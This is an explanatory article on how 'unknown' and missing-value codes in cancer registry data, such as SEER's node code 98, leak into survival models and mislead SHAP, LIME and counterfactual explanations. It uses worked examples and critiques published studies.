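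A code that seems to describe the patient's condition at diagnosis can also reflect later events. In KCR's *Reason for No Surgery*, code 2 covers patients whose other illnesses or advanced age ruled out an operation, and patients whose tumour progressed before the planned operation. That progression happened after diagnosis, so it could not be an input to a model that makes its prediction at diagnosis.

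A similar problem occurs in hospital data, with diagnosis codes rather than missing-value codes. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, studied models that predict whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. Many such models use the diagnosis codes from the same stay, which staff finalise only after the patient has left or died. If a patient comes in with stomach pain and dies after a cardiac arrest, the predictors then include "cardiac arrest".

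Ramadan and colleagues trained three types of model to predict death from diagnosis codes alone. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients to a US hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained the models on the earlier admissions and tested them on the latest 20 per cent, where the AUC was between 0.971 and 0.976. The most important codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that this code marks patients who were stable enough for clinicians to write down minor problems. Of these codes, the corneal injury code is the most like a missing-value code, because its signal comes from what staff took the time to record.

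Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this hospital's data, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the same stay, 37 (40 per cent) used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the database's documentation states that these codes are recorded after discharge. The AUC does not show how much of the models' performance came from leakage, because doctors already know about some diagnoses at admission, such as diabetes, and Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on those alone.

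### Codes that reveal the diagnosis period

Blank fields indicate when a case was coded, and therefore how long the patient could have been followed. So they can predict the label in a dataset even if they have no connection with the patient's health.

In a hypothetical registry, 1,000 patients are diagnosed at the start of 2013 and another 1,000 at the start of 2021, with follow-up until the end of 2022. In each group, 200 patients die within two years of diagnosis and 400 within five. Everyone in the 2013 group has a five-year label, 400 "died" and 600 "survived". In the 2021 group, 200 have the label "died", and the other 800 have no label because five years have not passed. If a researcher drops those 800, every remaining patient from 2021 has the label "died".

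The 2021 patients also have the blank code 1022 in the tumour-size field that ended in 2015. A third of the patients who died have this code, and none of the survivors do. A model that ranks patients only by whether they have the code reaches an AUC of 0.67, although the two groups have the same risk.

*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this administrative-cutoff leakage. It requires that the model can work out from its inputs roughly when a record was made, and that recent records have less possible follow-up. If follow-up ends at time τ and a record dates from time D, the longest possible follow-up is τ − D. For a prediction over n years, a record with τ − D below n can show that the patient died but not that the patient survived all n years.

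Xu and colleagues propose four checks:

- Train a separate model to predict the date of a record from the inputs. If it succeeds, a survival model could use the date too.
- Calculate the share of records that fall within n years of the cutoff. In the example above, it is half.
- Use the date alone as a risk score, with later dates counting as higher risk, and calculate its AUC and C-index. Values above 0.5 show how much a model could gain from the date.
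- Compare pairs of patients who have the same outcome and similar follow-up times, and count how often the trained model gives the later patient the higher risk. Xu and colleagues call this share the outcome-conditional date concordance. It should be about 0.5 if the model does not use the date.

A high value on the last two checks can also have an innocent cause, because the true risk may have changed over the years.

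Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 simulated records from 2018 to 2025, with a cutoff in 2026. Each record had 128 features, of which 32 could depend on the date and the rest were noise. None was related to the risk of the event. Even so, a classifier reached a five-year AUC of 0.74, and a discrete-time survival model reached 0.73, though both models had a C-index of only about 0.51. A Cox model, the standard statistical model for survival data, stayed near chance on both measures.

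The C-index rose when Xu and colleagues changed how the simulation recorded survivors. In practice, a database may record a death whenever it happens but count a living patient's follow-up only up to the last visit. Recent patients then appear among the early deaths but are seldom followed long enough to be the longer-lived patient in a pair. With survivors recorded this way, all three models had an AUC of at least 0.81 and a C-index of about 0.61, although they still had no information about risk.

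The usual statistical correction, which gives more weight to patients whose follow-up resembles that of censored patients, lowered the discrete-time model's AUC only from 0.73 to 0.70 in the first simulation. Weighting cannot add five-year survivors to years that are too recent to have any. Extending the follow-up or removing the recent records brought the AUC back to 0.50. In the asymmetric simulation, longer follow-up again worked, but removing recent records left an AUC of 0.63.

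Xu and colleagues found a similar result with real mammograms. They trained a model to predict cancer using 25,511 examinations of 8,702 women, taken from 2013 to August 2020. They did this twice with the same images and model design, once with follow-up that ended in August 2020 and once with follow-up extended to August 2025.

| Five-year results | Follow-up to 2020 | Follow-up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
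| Examinations without enough follow-up | 86% | 7% |
| AUC of the date alone | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| AUC of the model | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Outcome-conditional date concordance | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The cancer model never received the date as an input, but a separate model could estimate the year from the images with an AUC of 0.83. Longer follow-up cut the cancer model's five-year AUC by 0.18, while its C-index, which measures ranking over the whole period, fell only from 0.70 to 0.67.

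Xu and colleagues did not study SEER or missing-value codes, so applying their results to registry data is an inference. The first condition is easy to meet because a blank code can identify the coding period exactly, whereas a model has to estimate the year of a mammogram. The second depends on how the researcher selects patients. In a file of patients diagnosed from 2010 to 2022 and followed to the end of 2022, about 38 per cent have less than five years of possible follow-up if the same number are diagnosed each year. If the researcher includes only patients diagnosed up to 2017, everyone has at least five years. A model can still infer the period from the codes, but it can then benefit mainly from real changes in survival, unless the registry followed living patients less completely in later years.

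The choice of survival time may also matter. SEER lists one version based on active follow-up and another that presumes patients are alive. The first seems closer to Xu and colleagues' asymmetric case, in which the C-index also rose, but testing this would require an experiment on registry data.

Ordinary "unknown" codes can also indicate the period, though less precisely than blanks. In the National Cancer Database, the share of breast cancer patients with missing data fell from 78 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2015, according to Yang and colleagues. *Importance of clinical profiling to determine excess mortality in prolactinomas* reported that tumour size was missing for 897 of 3,378 patients in SEER data with prolactinomas, usually benign tumours of the pituitary gland. Size was missing less often in recent years and after surgery. But patients without a recorded size did not have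 clearly higher excess mortality. Deaths were 1.26 times the expected number in this group and 1.19 times in the others, with wide margins of error. A code can depend on both the period and the treatment without being a useful predictor of death.

### What exists at the moment of prediction

The table sorts these signals by whether they exist at diagnosis and after the first treatment, two common times for making a prediction, to show which would be leakage.

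| Origin of the code | At diagnosis | After the first treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision | The patient's frailty is known, but usually not the decision | The decision is known |
| Access to care | The hospital and home address are known, but not the gaps in the finished record | Some gaps are known, but the registrar may not have finished the record |
| Death | Not available | Not available for a patient who is still alive |
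| Diagnosis period | The date is known, but the length of follow-up is a property of the training data | The same |

A hospital may know the fact behind a code before the code is recorded. A surgeon knows on the day of the operation that the lymph nodes are still in place, but the registrar enters code 98 later, when compiling the record. To use the model on a new patient, someone at the hospital would have to enter the code following the registrar's rules.

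The table applies to individual patients, so it cannot be used to decide whether a whole column is safe. The node field contains 98 both for a patient whose surgeon advised against an operation and for one who died the week before a planned operation. SEER's field for why there was no surgery can distinguish these patients, but a model that receives only the node field gets the same value for both.

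## How different algorithms learn from the codes

Algorithms learn different things from a column that contains 98s because they can fit different relationships. A linear model fits one slope to the whole column, so the code distorts the estimated effect of the real node counts. Decision trees and neural networks can treat the code separately and still learn from the counts.

### Cox and other linear models

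The Cox model predicts a patient's hazard, which is roughly the chance of dying at a given moment for someone who is still alive. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, give a formula that, written out, is:

h(t, x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

The values x₁ to xₖ are the patient's features, such as age and the number of positive nodes. The baseline hazard λ₀(t) changes over time but is the same for everyone. Training sets the coefficients β. Each extra unit of a feature multiplies the hazard by exp(β), so the step from 0 to 1 node has the same effect as the step from 97 to 98.

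Suppose each cancerous node raises the hazard by 6 per cent, and patients with code 98 have 2.5 times the hazard of patients with no cancerous nodes. The correct slope for real counts is ln(1.06), or about 0.058. With that slope, a value of 98 would multiply the hazard by 1.06⁹⁸, which is about 300. The patients with the code do not die nearly that fast, so training lowers the slope. If there are enough of them to dominate the fit, the slope ends up close to the value that suits the code:

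β = ln(2.5) / 98 ≈ 0.00935

Ten cancerous nodes then multiply the predicted hazard by exp(10 × 0.00935), or about 1.10, an increase of 10 per cent when the true increase is 79 per cent. The model's predictions are about right for patients whose nodes nobody examined, but for everyone else the node count barely changes the prediction.

The slope can have the wrong sign. If surgeons leave the nodes in place mostly in patients with small tumours, patients with code 98 might have half the hazard of those with no cancerous nodes. The slope is then ln(0.5)/98, or about −0.0071, and ten cancerous nodes appear to lower the hazard by 7 per cent.

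A single slope also gives neighbouring codes similar hazards. With a slope of 0.00935, the hazards for code 95 (cancer in a needle sample) and code 98 differ by only 3 per cent.

The code 98 distorts the model because it is so far from the real counts. In the first example, a code of 16 would do almost no harm, since 1.06¹⁶ is about 2.5. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) proposes a method that chooses the replacement for missing values together with the model's coefficients. In one of the paper's examples, the largest values of a feature are missing. The best replacement for a linear model is the average of those missing values, and using the average of the recorded values gives worse predictions.

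Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no labels, has the same problem because it uses the same kind of weighted sum.

Analysts often standardise each column before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 800 patients have real counts with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and another 200 have code 98. The 98s raise the column's mean to 21.2 and its standard deviation to 38.6.

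| Value in the node field | Standardised with the 98s included | Standardised on real counts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.52 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.29 | 2.00 |
| 98 | 1.99 | – |

The gap between zero and ten cancerous nodes shrinks from 2.5 units to 0.26. About 99 per cent of the column's variance now comes from the difference between patients with and without the code, so the column is nearly a yes/no flag for unexamined nodes.

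Standardising does not change the predictions of an ordinary Cox model, because the coefficient adjusts to the new units. It does affect models that penalise large coefficients, such as ridge and lasso regression. The coefficient would need to be 2.25 to represent the 6 per cent effect of each real node if the 98s are included when standardising, compared with 0.23 if only real counts are used. The penalty therefore shrinks the estimated effect of real nodes more when the 98s are included, even if the analyst adds a separate column that marks the code.

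### How well the code alone ranks patients

In another invented group of 1,000 patients, each patient has a yes/no label for death within five years. Surgeons removed nodes from 800 of them, and 30 per cent of these patients die. The other 200 have code 98, and 70 per cent of them die.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes examined | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Code 98 | 140 | 60 | 200 |
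| All | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has code 98 gives the same high score to everyone with the code and the same low score to everyone else. Its AUC compares the scores of each of the 380 patients who died with those of each of the 620 who survived, which makes 235,600 pairs.

- In 140 × 560 = 78,400 pairs, only the patient who died has the code, so the model ranks the pair correctly.
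- In 240 × 60 = 14,400 pairs, only the survivor has it, so the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 142,800 pairs, both patients have the same score. A tie counts as half.

The AUC is (78,400 + 71,400) / 235,600, or about 0.64. The code is present in 36.8 per cent of the patients who died and 9.7 per cent of those who survived. For a yes/no predictor, adding half the difference between these shares to 0.5 gives the same AUC.

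This is higher than the 0.56 from the single missing-data flag for breast cancer in the SEER figures, because the invented survival gap is much wider. Neither number measures how much a code would add to a model that already has age and stage.

### Trees and boosting

A decision tree divides patients into groups with a series of yes/no questions about their features, such as whether the node count is above 3. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The exact search in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, sorts the patients by each feature, tries every possible threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the model's error (Chen and Guestrin, 2016).

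A threshold of 97.5 puts patients with code 98 on one side and patients with real counts on the other. XGBoost scores such a split by its gain:

gain = ½ × (G_L²/H_L + G_R²/H_R − G²/H)

For a yes/no label, G is the number of deaths the model currently predicts in a group minus the number that occurred. H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the group's patients, where p is the predicted risk. L and R stand for the left and right groups, and G and H without either letter refer to all patients. This version omits the full formula's two penalties for complexity.

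Suppose the model starts by predicting the overall death rate, 38 per cent, for all 1,000 patients. It predicts 76 deaths among the 200 with the code, but 140 occur, so G is −64, and H is 47.1. For the other 800, G is 64 and H is 188.5. The gain is ½ × (21.7 + 86.9), or 54.3.

The tree compares this gain with the gain from splitting on the real counts. Suppose 400 of the 800 patients have no cancerous nodes and 20 per cent of them die, while the other 400 have at least one and 40 per cent of them die. A threshold of 0.5 separates the first group from everyone else and has a gain of 45.8, which is smaller, so the tree splits off the code first.

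XGBoost then adjusts each group's log-odds of death by −G/H. This moves the predicted risk to 70 per cent for patients with the code and 30 per cent for the rest, which matches the data almost exactly after a single split. In practice, the program takes smaller steps and repeats the split over several trees. A second split at 0.5 separates patients with no cancerous nodes from those with some, so the code does not weaken the effect of the real counts as it does in a Cox model.

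A linear model with a positive slope also ranks patients with no cancerous nodes lowest and patients with code 98 highest. With this column alone, it can order the three groups as well as the tree does, so the AUC and C-index may not reveal the error in the size of its predicted risks. Once the model has other features, this error also affects the ranking, because a small difference in age can then outweigh ten cancerous nodes.

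Because a tree uses only the order of the values, standardising the column does not change the exact search. Faster versions group values into bins, but this rarely hides the code. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, a boosting program in Python, uses up to 255 bins by default, more than the 100 possible values of a two-digit field. It also requires at least 20 patients in each final group by default, so a code recorded for only a dozen patients cannot have a group to itself.

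Random survival forests apply the same idea to survival times. They usually choose splits with the log-rank statistic, which compares the number of deaths in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. Each tree then estimates a survival curve for the patients in each final group, and the forest averages the curves over many trees.

A forest's predicted survival curves can cross, whereas Haider and colleagues point out that those of a Cox model cannot. This matters for codes that result from early deaths. A forest can learn that patients with an "unknown" stage often die in the first month and that those who survive it do about as well as other patients. An ordinary Cox model has to describe the code with one hazard ratio for the whole follow-up.

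### What happens when codes become blanks

Analysts who notice the 98s often replace them with a missing-value marker such as NaN. This removes the false counts from the column, but the model can still learn from which values are missing.

Many tree programs accept missing values directly, which is known as native handling. In XGBoost, each split has a default direction for patients whose value is missing. To find it, the program scans the recorded values twice, once with all missing values on the right and once with all of them on the left, and keeps the better result. The search includes a split with every recorded value on one side and every missing value on the other. In the example, this split separates the same 200 patients as the threshold of 97.5 and has the same gain of 54.3.

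Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, describe this approach as "missing incorporated in attribute". It allows three kinds of split:

- low values and missing values against high values
- low values against high values and missing values
- recorded values against missing values

They also note that a program without native handling of missing values can get the same effect from two copies of the column, one with an extremely high number in place of each missing value and one with an extremely low number. A column that still contains 98s is equivalent to the first copy and allows the second and third kinds of split. Replacing the codes with blanks adds the first kind, which gives the tree more ways to use missingness.

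On the scikit-learn mailing list, a user named Martin described a set of features that was missing for about 90 per cent of the training data. Positive cases were much more common where these features were present. The features were always present in the test data, and the model predicted far too many positives. Martin wanted a classifier that could handle missing values without filling them in or learning from the fact that they were missing. Varoquaux (2023), in *classification model that can handle missing values w/o learning from missing values*, replied that these two requirements seemed to contradict each other.

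Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, measured how native handling affected an existing model that predicts dementia. They tested the model on 50,041 participants from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers. They compared native handling with a version that filled each gap with a random draw from the recorded values, so that the model could not recognise which values had been missing.

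| | Native handling | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.841 |
| Average precision | 0.127 | 0.118 |

Average precision focuses on the positive cases, which are rare here. Both differences are small, even though missing data was associated with dementia in this cohort. Among participants with no gaps in the 38 predictors of Kavaklı and Tek's own model, 1.76 per cent developed dementia, compared with 3.61 per cent of those with three or four gaps. The differences may be small partly because age is a strong predictor of dementia, with an AUC of 0.799 by itself, which left less for the gaps to add. The comparison may also overstate the gaps' contribution, because random values add noise as well as hiding the gaps.

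The effect of a blank depends on the program and its settings. XGBoost's linear version treats missing values as zeros, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient whose nodes nobody examined is then counted among patients with no cancerous nodes, the group with the best outlook. If the data are in a sparse format, which leaves out zeros, the tree version treats the omitted entries as missing, so it groups patients who have no cancerous nodes with those whose values are blank.

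XGBoost also has a setting that treats a chosen number as missing. The setting applies to the whole input, so using it for the code 98 would also mark a real tumour size of 98 millimetres as missing.

Native handling of missing values is fairly new in survival software. The Python library scikit-survival added it for random survival forests in version 0.23 (*What's new in 0.23*, 2024). A fix in February 2026 changed how these forests split on missing values with the log-rank statistic (scikit-survival, 2026). Rerunning a study that used an earlier version may therefore give different results from the same file.

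Few modellers seem to examine such details. Chen and Cummings (2025) asked 70 machine-learning researchers and engineers how they would treat two datasets with missing values, in *To impute or not to impute*. Four in five did not mention looking into the pattern of the gaps or the reasons for them. About half proposed a simple replacement, such as the column's mean, without checking why the values were missing. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so these proportions may not apply to people who work with registry data.

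### One-hot encoding and neural networks

One-hot encoding replaces a column with yes/no columns, one for each value. Code 98 then has its own column and coefficient. In the Cox example, that coefficient would be ln(2.5), or about 0.92, and the code would no longer influence the estimated effect of the real counts. But the model loses the order of the counts and has to estimate the effect of 17 nodes separately from the effect of 18, often from a handful of patients. One-hot encoding is therefore better suited to fields with few values, such as grade, where it stops code 9 from counting as the worst grade.

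The new column also makes the code easier for a model to use. For categorical variables, Bertsimas and colleagues recommend treating "missing" as its own category when the aim is accurate prediction. They compared this with filling in the most common category on 41 datasets with missing categorical values. The separate category gave clearly better predictions with simulated outcomes, but made no significant difference with the real outcomes. They suggest that limited data and limited models may explain this.

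Some tree programs accept categories without one-hot encoding but have their own rules for codes. According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, the program treats negative category codes and categories that did not occur in the training data as missing. If a registry introduces a new code after training, the model treats that code as a blank field.

A neural network can take the node count as a single column and still fit a jump at code 98. It consists of layers of simple units, a common type of which outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. A unit that computes max(0, x − 90) gives 0 for every real count and 8 for code 98. Training can change this unit's weight to adjust the prediction for code 98 without affecting the predictions for real counts. The unit also outputs 5 for code 95 and 9 for code 99, so the network needs more units to tell the codes apart. In neural versions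 of the Cox model, the network's output replaces the weighted sum in the hazard formula.

Standardising matters more for neural networks than for trees. If the 98s are included when standardising, counts from 0 to 10 span only 0.26 standard deviations, and the network must learn a steep curve within that range to distinguish them. It can do this, but usually only with more training or more data.

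The replacement value also affects how hard the network's task is. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that even when each missing value is estimated perfectly, the best prediction function generally has jumps, which make it hard to learn. Code 98 is easier in one respect, because few patients have counts near it and the network can change its prediction gradually across the empty range. If the analyst uses the average count instead, patients with missing values lie among those with real counts, and the network has to fit a sharp spike at one point.

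### Why a constant can work as well as a blank

Statisticians have long warned against replacing missing values with a constant because it distorts averages and correlations. But Josse and colleagues proved that it can be harmless for prediction. A sufficiently flexible algorithm trained on the filled-in data can be consistent, which means that its error falls to the lowest possible level with unlimited data.

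The proof requires that the algorithm can distinguish the constant from real measurements. With unlimited data, a flexible algorithm can base each prediction on patients with almost identical features. If the feature is continuous, practically no real measurement exactly equals the constant, so the patients with that value are those whose measurement is missing. For them, the algorithm predicts the average outcome of patients who also lack the measurement and have the same other features. For everyone else, it predicts from the real measurement.

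The theorem has several conditions:

- The other features are complete, and once they are known, whether the value is missing does not depend on the value itself. This is a form of missing at random.
- Missingness has no connection with the outcome beyond what the features explain.
- The algorithm can approach the best possible prediction for any kind of data. Some tree and nearest-neighbour methods can do this, but linear models cannot.
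- The constant is the same in training and in use.
- The features are continuous. For a feature with separate values, such as a count, the replacement has to be an extra category.

Code 98 meets the last condition in practice, because real counts in the field stop at 90. The first two conditions are doubtful for registry data, because a surgeon may leave the nodes alone if they look cancerous or if the patient is frail. A coding change can violate the fourth condition, as when SEER replaced 99 with 999 in one lymph node field.

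Le Morvan and colleagues later extended the result to every pattern of missingness, including values not missing at random, and to almost every way of filling the gaps. However, learning the best function may take a very large amount of data. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the result to discrete features and found that it depends on whether the algorithm can distinguish replacement values from observed ones. They conclude that replacement values used for prediction should be "as conspicuous as possible".

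Their formula shows what happens if an analyst replaces 98 with 0. Let m be the share of patients whose value is missing, and r the share whose real value equals the replacement. The probability that a patient with this value was originally missing is:

a = m / (m + r)

In the group of 1,000, 200 patients have no node count and 400 have a real count of 0, so a is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. A flexible model predicts the same weighted average for all 600, ⅓ × 70 + ⅔ × 20, or about 37 per cent. That is far too low for patients with unexamined nodes and nearly twice the true risk of those with no cancerous nodes. If missing counts are coded 98 instead, r is 0 and a is 1, so the model can predict 70 per cent for the unexamined patients and 20 per cent for those with a real count of 0.

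These theorems concern accuracy on patients from the same source as the training data, and under them the information in the gaps is a legitimate part of the prediction. Kavaklı and Tek rejected constants because they did not want their model to learn how the UK Biobank collected its data, which a flexible model can do by detecting the constant.

SEER's default code for chemotherapy, 0, means either "no" or "unknown". No algorithm can tell from this column alone which patients coded 0 went untreated, however much data it has. Other features can only make it more or less likely that a patient was treated.

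## How explanations turn codes into false clinical findings

A model can use code 98 to make accurate predictions for registry patients, and this misleads no one until someone explains the model. SHAP and LIME, the two most common explanation methods, describe what the model computed but label the result with the column's name, so an explanation that correctly describes the model can still be wrong about the patient.

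### What SHAP and LIME calculate

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues point out in *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights* (2021) that it is not the change in the prediction after removing the feature. It also does not show what would happen to the patient if the feature's value were different.

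Suppose a tree model for the 1,000 invented patients uses only the node field and predicts the true death rate in each group. Its average prediction is 38 per cent. With a single feature, a patient's SHAP value is the model's prediction for that patient minus this average.

| Value in the node field | Patients | Predicted risk | SHAP value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20% | −18 |
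| 1 or more | 400 | 40% | +2 |
| 98 | 200 | 70% | +32 |

Researchers usually rank features by the mean size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign. Here the mean is 14.4 points. Patients with code 98 make up a fifth of the group but contribute 6.4 of those points (44 per cent). A bar chart shows only the 14.4-point mean, labelled "regional nodes positive". For a model trained only on the 800 patients with real counts, the bar would show 10 points.

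Another common chart shows each patient as a dot, positioned by SHAP value and coloured from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. If the colour scale runs from 0 to 98, the red dots all represent codes, and a patient with ten cancerous nodes is only a tenth of the way along the scale and looks almost as blue as a patient with none.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a model's prediction for one patient at a time. It creates many altered copies of the patient's record and obtains the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The simpler model's largest coefficients serve as the explanation.

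LIME's standard software for tables first divides each numeric column into four ranges at the quartiles. If more than a quarter of the patients have code 98, the upper quartile is 98. The explanation may then use a range such as "more than 1 and up to 98", which includes both patients with several cancerous nodes and patients whose nodes nobody examined.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) reviews versions of both methods for survival models, including SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t). These versions handle predictions that change over time, but they use the input columns as they are, so they treat the code 98 as an ordinary number.

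### Wrong quantity, wrong direction, wrong kind of fact

The simplest error is to read the code 98 as a count and so attribute the 32 extra points in the table above to 98 cancerous nodes.

The code can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose surgeons mostly leave the nodes in place when tumours are small, and only 10 per cent of patients with code 98 die. The average risk is then 26 per cent, and the SHAP values are −6 points for no cancerous nodes, +14 for one or more, and −16 for code 98. The red dots now lie at the low-risk end of the chart, as if a very large number of cancerous nodes protected the patient. The model still correctly links cancerous nodes to higher risk among patients with real counts.

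A reader who knows what 98 means can still mistake a fact about the record, or about a doctor's decision, for a fact about the disease, and then treat the explanation as advice. For example, surgeons may leave nodes unexamined because patients are too frail for a larger operation. If "no nodes examined" then raises the predicted risk, a reader may conclude that examining more nodes would save lives, even though it would not make those patients less frail.

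Counterfactual explanations lead to this error most directly. They show the smallest change in a patient's features that would produce a better prediction. Langbein and colleagues discuss a published example in which a patient is told that three tablets instead of one would have lengthened the predicted time. They call the causal conclusion highly questionable, although the method encourages people to draw it.

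Code 98 can make such an explanation absurd. If a tree separates the code from real counts at 97.5, the smallest change that lowers the predicted risk is from 98 to 97, which in the example lowers it from 70 to 40 per cent. But 97 means that the nodes contained cancer, so the explanation implies that the patient's predicted risk would be lower with cancer in the lymph nodes. Langbein and colleagues list plausibility as one criterion for a good counterfactual, but a plausibility test might not help here, because 97 is a valid value.

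### Code 98 in models of colorectal, stomach and liver cancer

*Stage-Specific Cancer Survival Prediction Enriched by Explainable Machine Learning* (Poorhasani and Iancu, 2026) is a published case involving code 98. Poorhasani and Iancu used SEER records of patients diagnosed from 2004 to 2015: 53,100 with colorectal cancer, 11,350 with stomach cancer and 13,700 with liver cancer. They classed patients as survivors if they were still alive after at least 60 months of follow-up, and as non-survivors if they died of the cancer before then. They excluded everyone else.

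They removed rows with missing values in any selected feature. The features included age, tumour size, the surgery code, and the numbers of regional nodes examined and positive. They treated the two node counts as numeric and standardised them. For each cancer, they trained separate models for localised, regional and distant disease, using logistic regression, random forests, AdaBoost and CatBoost. CatBoost did best overall, with AUCs for colorectal cancer of 0.821 for localised, 0.809 for regional and 0.860 for distant disease.

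Poorhasani and Iancu then explained the CatBoost models, using SHAP to rank features across each group and LIME for the individual patients with the lowest predicted chance of survival. "Regional nodes positive" with the value 98 was among the top five LIME features for regional colorectal cancer and regional stomach cancer. The code had therefore remained in the data after missing values were removed, probably because the software treated it as an ordinary number.

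Poorhasani and Iancu explain that 98 means no pathological examination of the nodes, so they did not mistake it for a count. They call the result "clinically logical" because nodes matter most in regional disease and a lack of examination may reflect limits in diagnosis or treatment that go with poorer outcomes. This account is reasonable and fits the poor survival of the pancreatic cancer patients whose surgeons removed no nodes. They also warn that SHAP and LIME can mislead users who do not know those methods' assumptions, and ask for human oversight.

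Their account is weaker on why the code appeared only in regional disease. They describe a 90-year-old patient with localised colorectal cancer, for whom LIME listed "regional nodes examined = 0" among the strongest reasons for predicting death. Under SEER's rules, a patient with 00 in that field has 98 in "regional nodes positive", so the same fact also influenced a prediction for localised disease, through a different column. When two columns hold the same information, the model may use either or both, and the explanation reflects whichever it uses. The absence of 98 from the other stages therefore does not show that the lack of examination mattered less there.

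The LIME results also come from patients at the extreme of predicted risk, so they cannot show how much the code affected a typical prediction. Poorhasani and Iancu suggest that the "prognostic role" of code 98 may warrant further clinical investigation. That investigation would first need to establish why nobody examined these patients' nodes.

### More cancerous nodes than nodes examined

Poorhasani and Iancu support their explanations with a table of averages for survivors and non-survivors. They conclude from it that non-survivors had more positive lymph nodes, and that this agreement with SHAP and LIME increases confidence in the models. But in all six groups, the average number of positive nodes is higher than the average number examined. True counts cannot produce this result, because pathologists can find cancer only in nodes they examine.

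The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculations from those figures.

| Group | Mean nodes positive | Mean nodes examined | Minimum share with code 98 | Estimated share with code 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal, survivors | 18.9 | 16.0 | 3% | 18% |
| Colorectal, non-survivors | 37.8 | 13.8 | 24% | 37% |
| Stomach, survivors | 43.3 | 11.1 | 33% | 43% |
| Stomach, non-survivors | 70.0 | 7.1 | 64% | 71% |
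| Liver, survivors | 84.1 | 2.5 | 83% | 86% |
| Liver, non-survivors | 96.3 | 6.8 | 91% | 98% |

The minimum follows from the gap between the two averages. Positive nodes minus examined nodes is zero or less for a patient with real counts, and 98 for a patient with 98 in the positive-nodes field and 00 in the examined-nodes field. If the average gap among liver cancer survivors is 81.6, at least 81.6/98, or 83 per cent, of them must have code 98. This assumes that few patients have code 97 together with a known number of examined nodes, which would also create a large gap.

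The estimate needs a stronger assumption, that 98 is the only code in the column and that patients with real counts have two cancerous nodes on average. If p is the share with the code, the column's mean is:

mean = 98p + 2(1 − p), so p = (mean − 2) / 96

For colorectal survivors, this gives 16.9/96, or 18 per cent. The result changes little with other plausible counts. If colorectal survivors averaged one cancerous node and non-survivors five, the survivors' share would still be 18 per cent and the non-survivors' would be 35 per cent instead of 37.

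The assumption of a single code fails for liver cancer non-survivors. At least 91 per cent of them had no nodes examined, so the rest would need to average about 78 examined nodes to bring the group's average to 6.8. It is much more likely that some have a code such as 95 or 99 in the examined field. Other codes in the positive-node field would then account for part of the estimated 98 per cent. The codes in the examined field probably also explain why liver cancer non-survivors appear to have had more nodes examined than survivors, contrary to the paper's general statement that survivors had more.

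Registry averages look quite different when the columns hold only counts. Moncada-Torres and colleagues studied 36,658 Dutch women who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. On average, surgeons removed 8.13 nodes, of which 1.53 contained cancer. The two fields were reported as 98.7 and 97.6 per cent complete, so the researchers knew there were gaps to fill.

Tumour size does not have this problem in the three cancers. Poorhasani and Iancu report means between 27.9 and 47.8 millimetres. If 1 per cent of patients had kept the "unknown" code 999, it would have added about 10 millimetres to each mean. They apparently removed most of these patients, so their cleaning seems to have worked for tumour size but failed for another field.

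The averages therefore do not support the conclusion that non-survivors had more cancerous nodes. The estimate in the table reproduces the published means exactly, even though it gives both groups the same true average of two. Non-survivors may well have had more cancerous nodes, but that would have to be shown among patients whose nodes were examined. The small p-values do not support the conclusion either, because a difference between the groups in the share of patients with missing-value codes is enough to produce them.

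The estimated shares imply that a model given only whether a patient had code 98 would reach an AUC of about 0.60 for colorectal cancer, 0.64 for stomach cancer and 0.56 for liver cancer, with all stages combined. These figures do not measure how much the code added to the accuracy of a model that already had age, surgery and the number of nodes examined. CatBoost can separate 98 from real counts, so its predictions for SEER patients may be about as accurate as the reported AUCs suggest. Logistic regression can fit only a single slope to the variable, and its AUC for regional colorectal cancer was lower, at 0.758. The code may have contributed to that gap, but so may boosting's other advantages.

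### "Unknown" among the top features of other models

Other recent SEER models that record missing values as categories instead of numbers have the same problem. A category called "unknown" is harder to misread than the code 98, but charts and discussions often give only the variable's name and omit the category.

In *Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis for 3-year mortality*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied 41,057 men whose prostate cancer had spread to distant sites at diagnosis. The Gleason score, a grade that pathologists assign to prostate tissue, was missing for 41.6 per cent of them. The paper shows these men as a separate category, "Gleason not assessed/no biopsy". In the SHAP ranking for cancer deaths within three years, that category came second, behind age and ahead of the highest Gleason scores.

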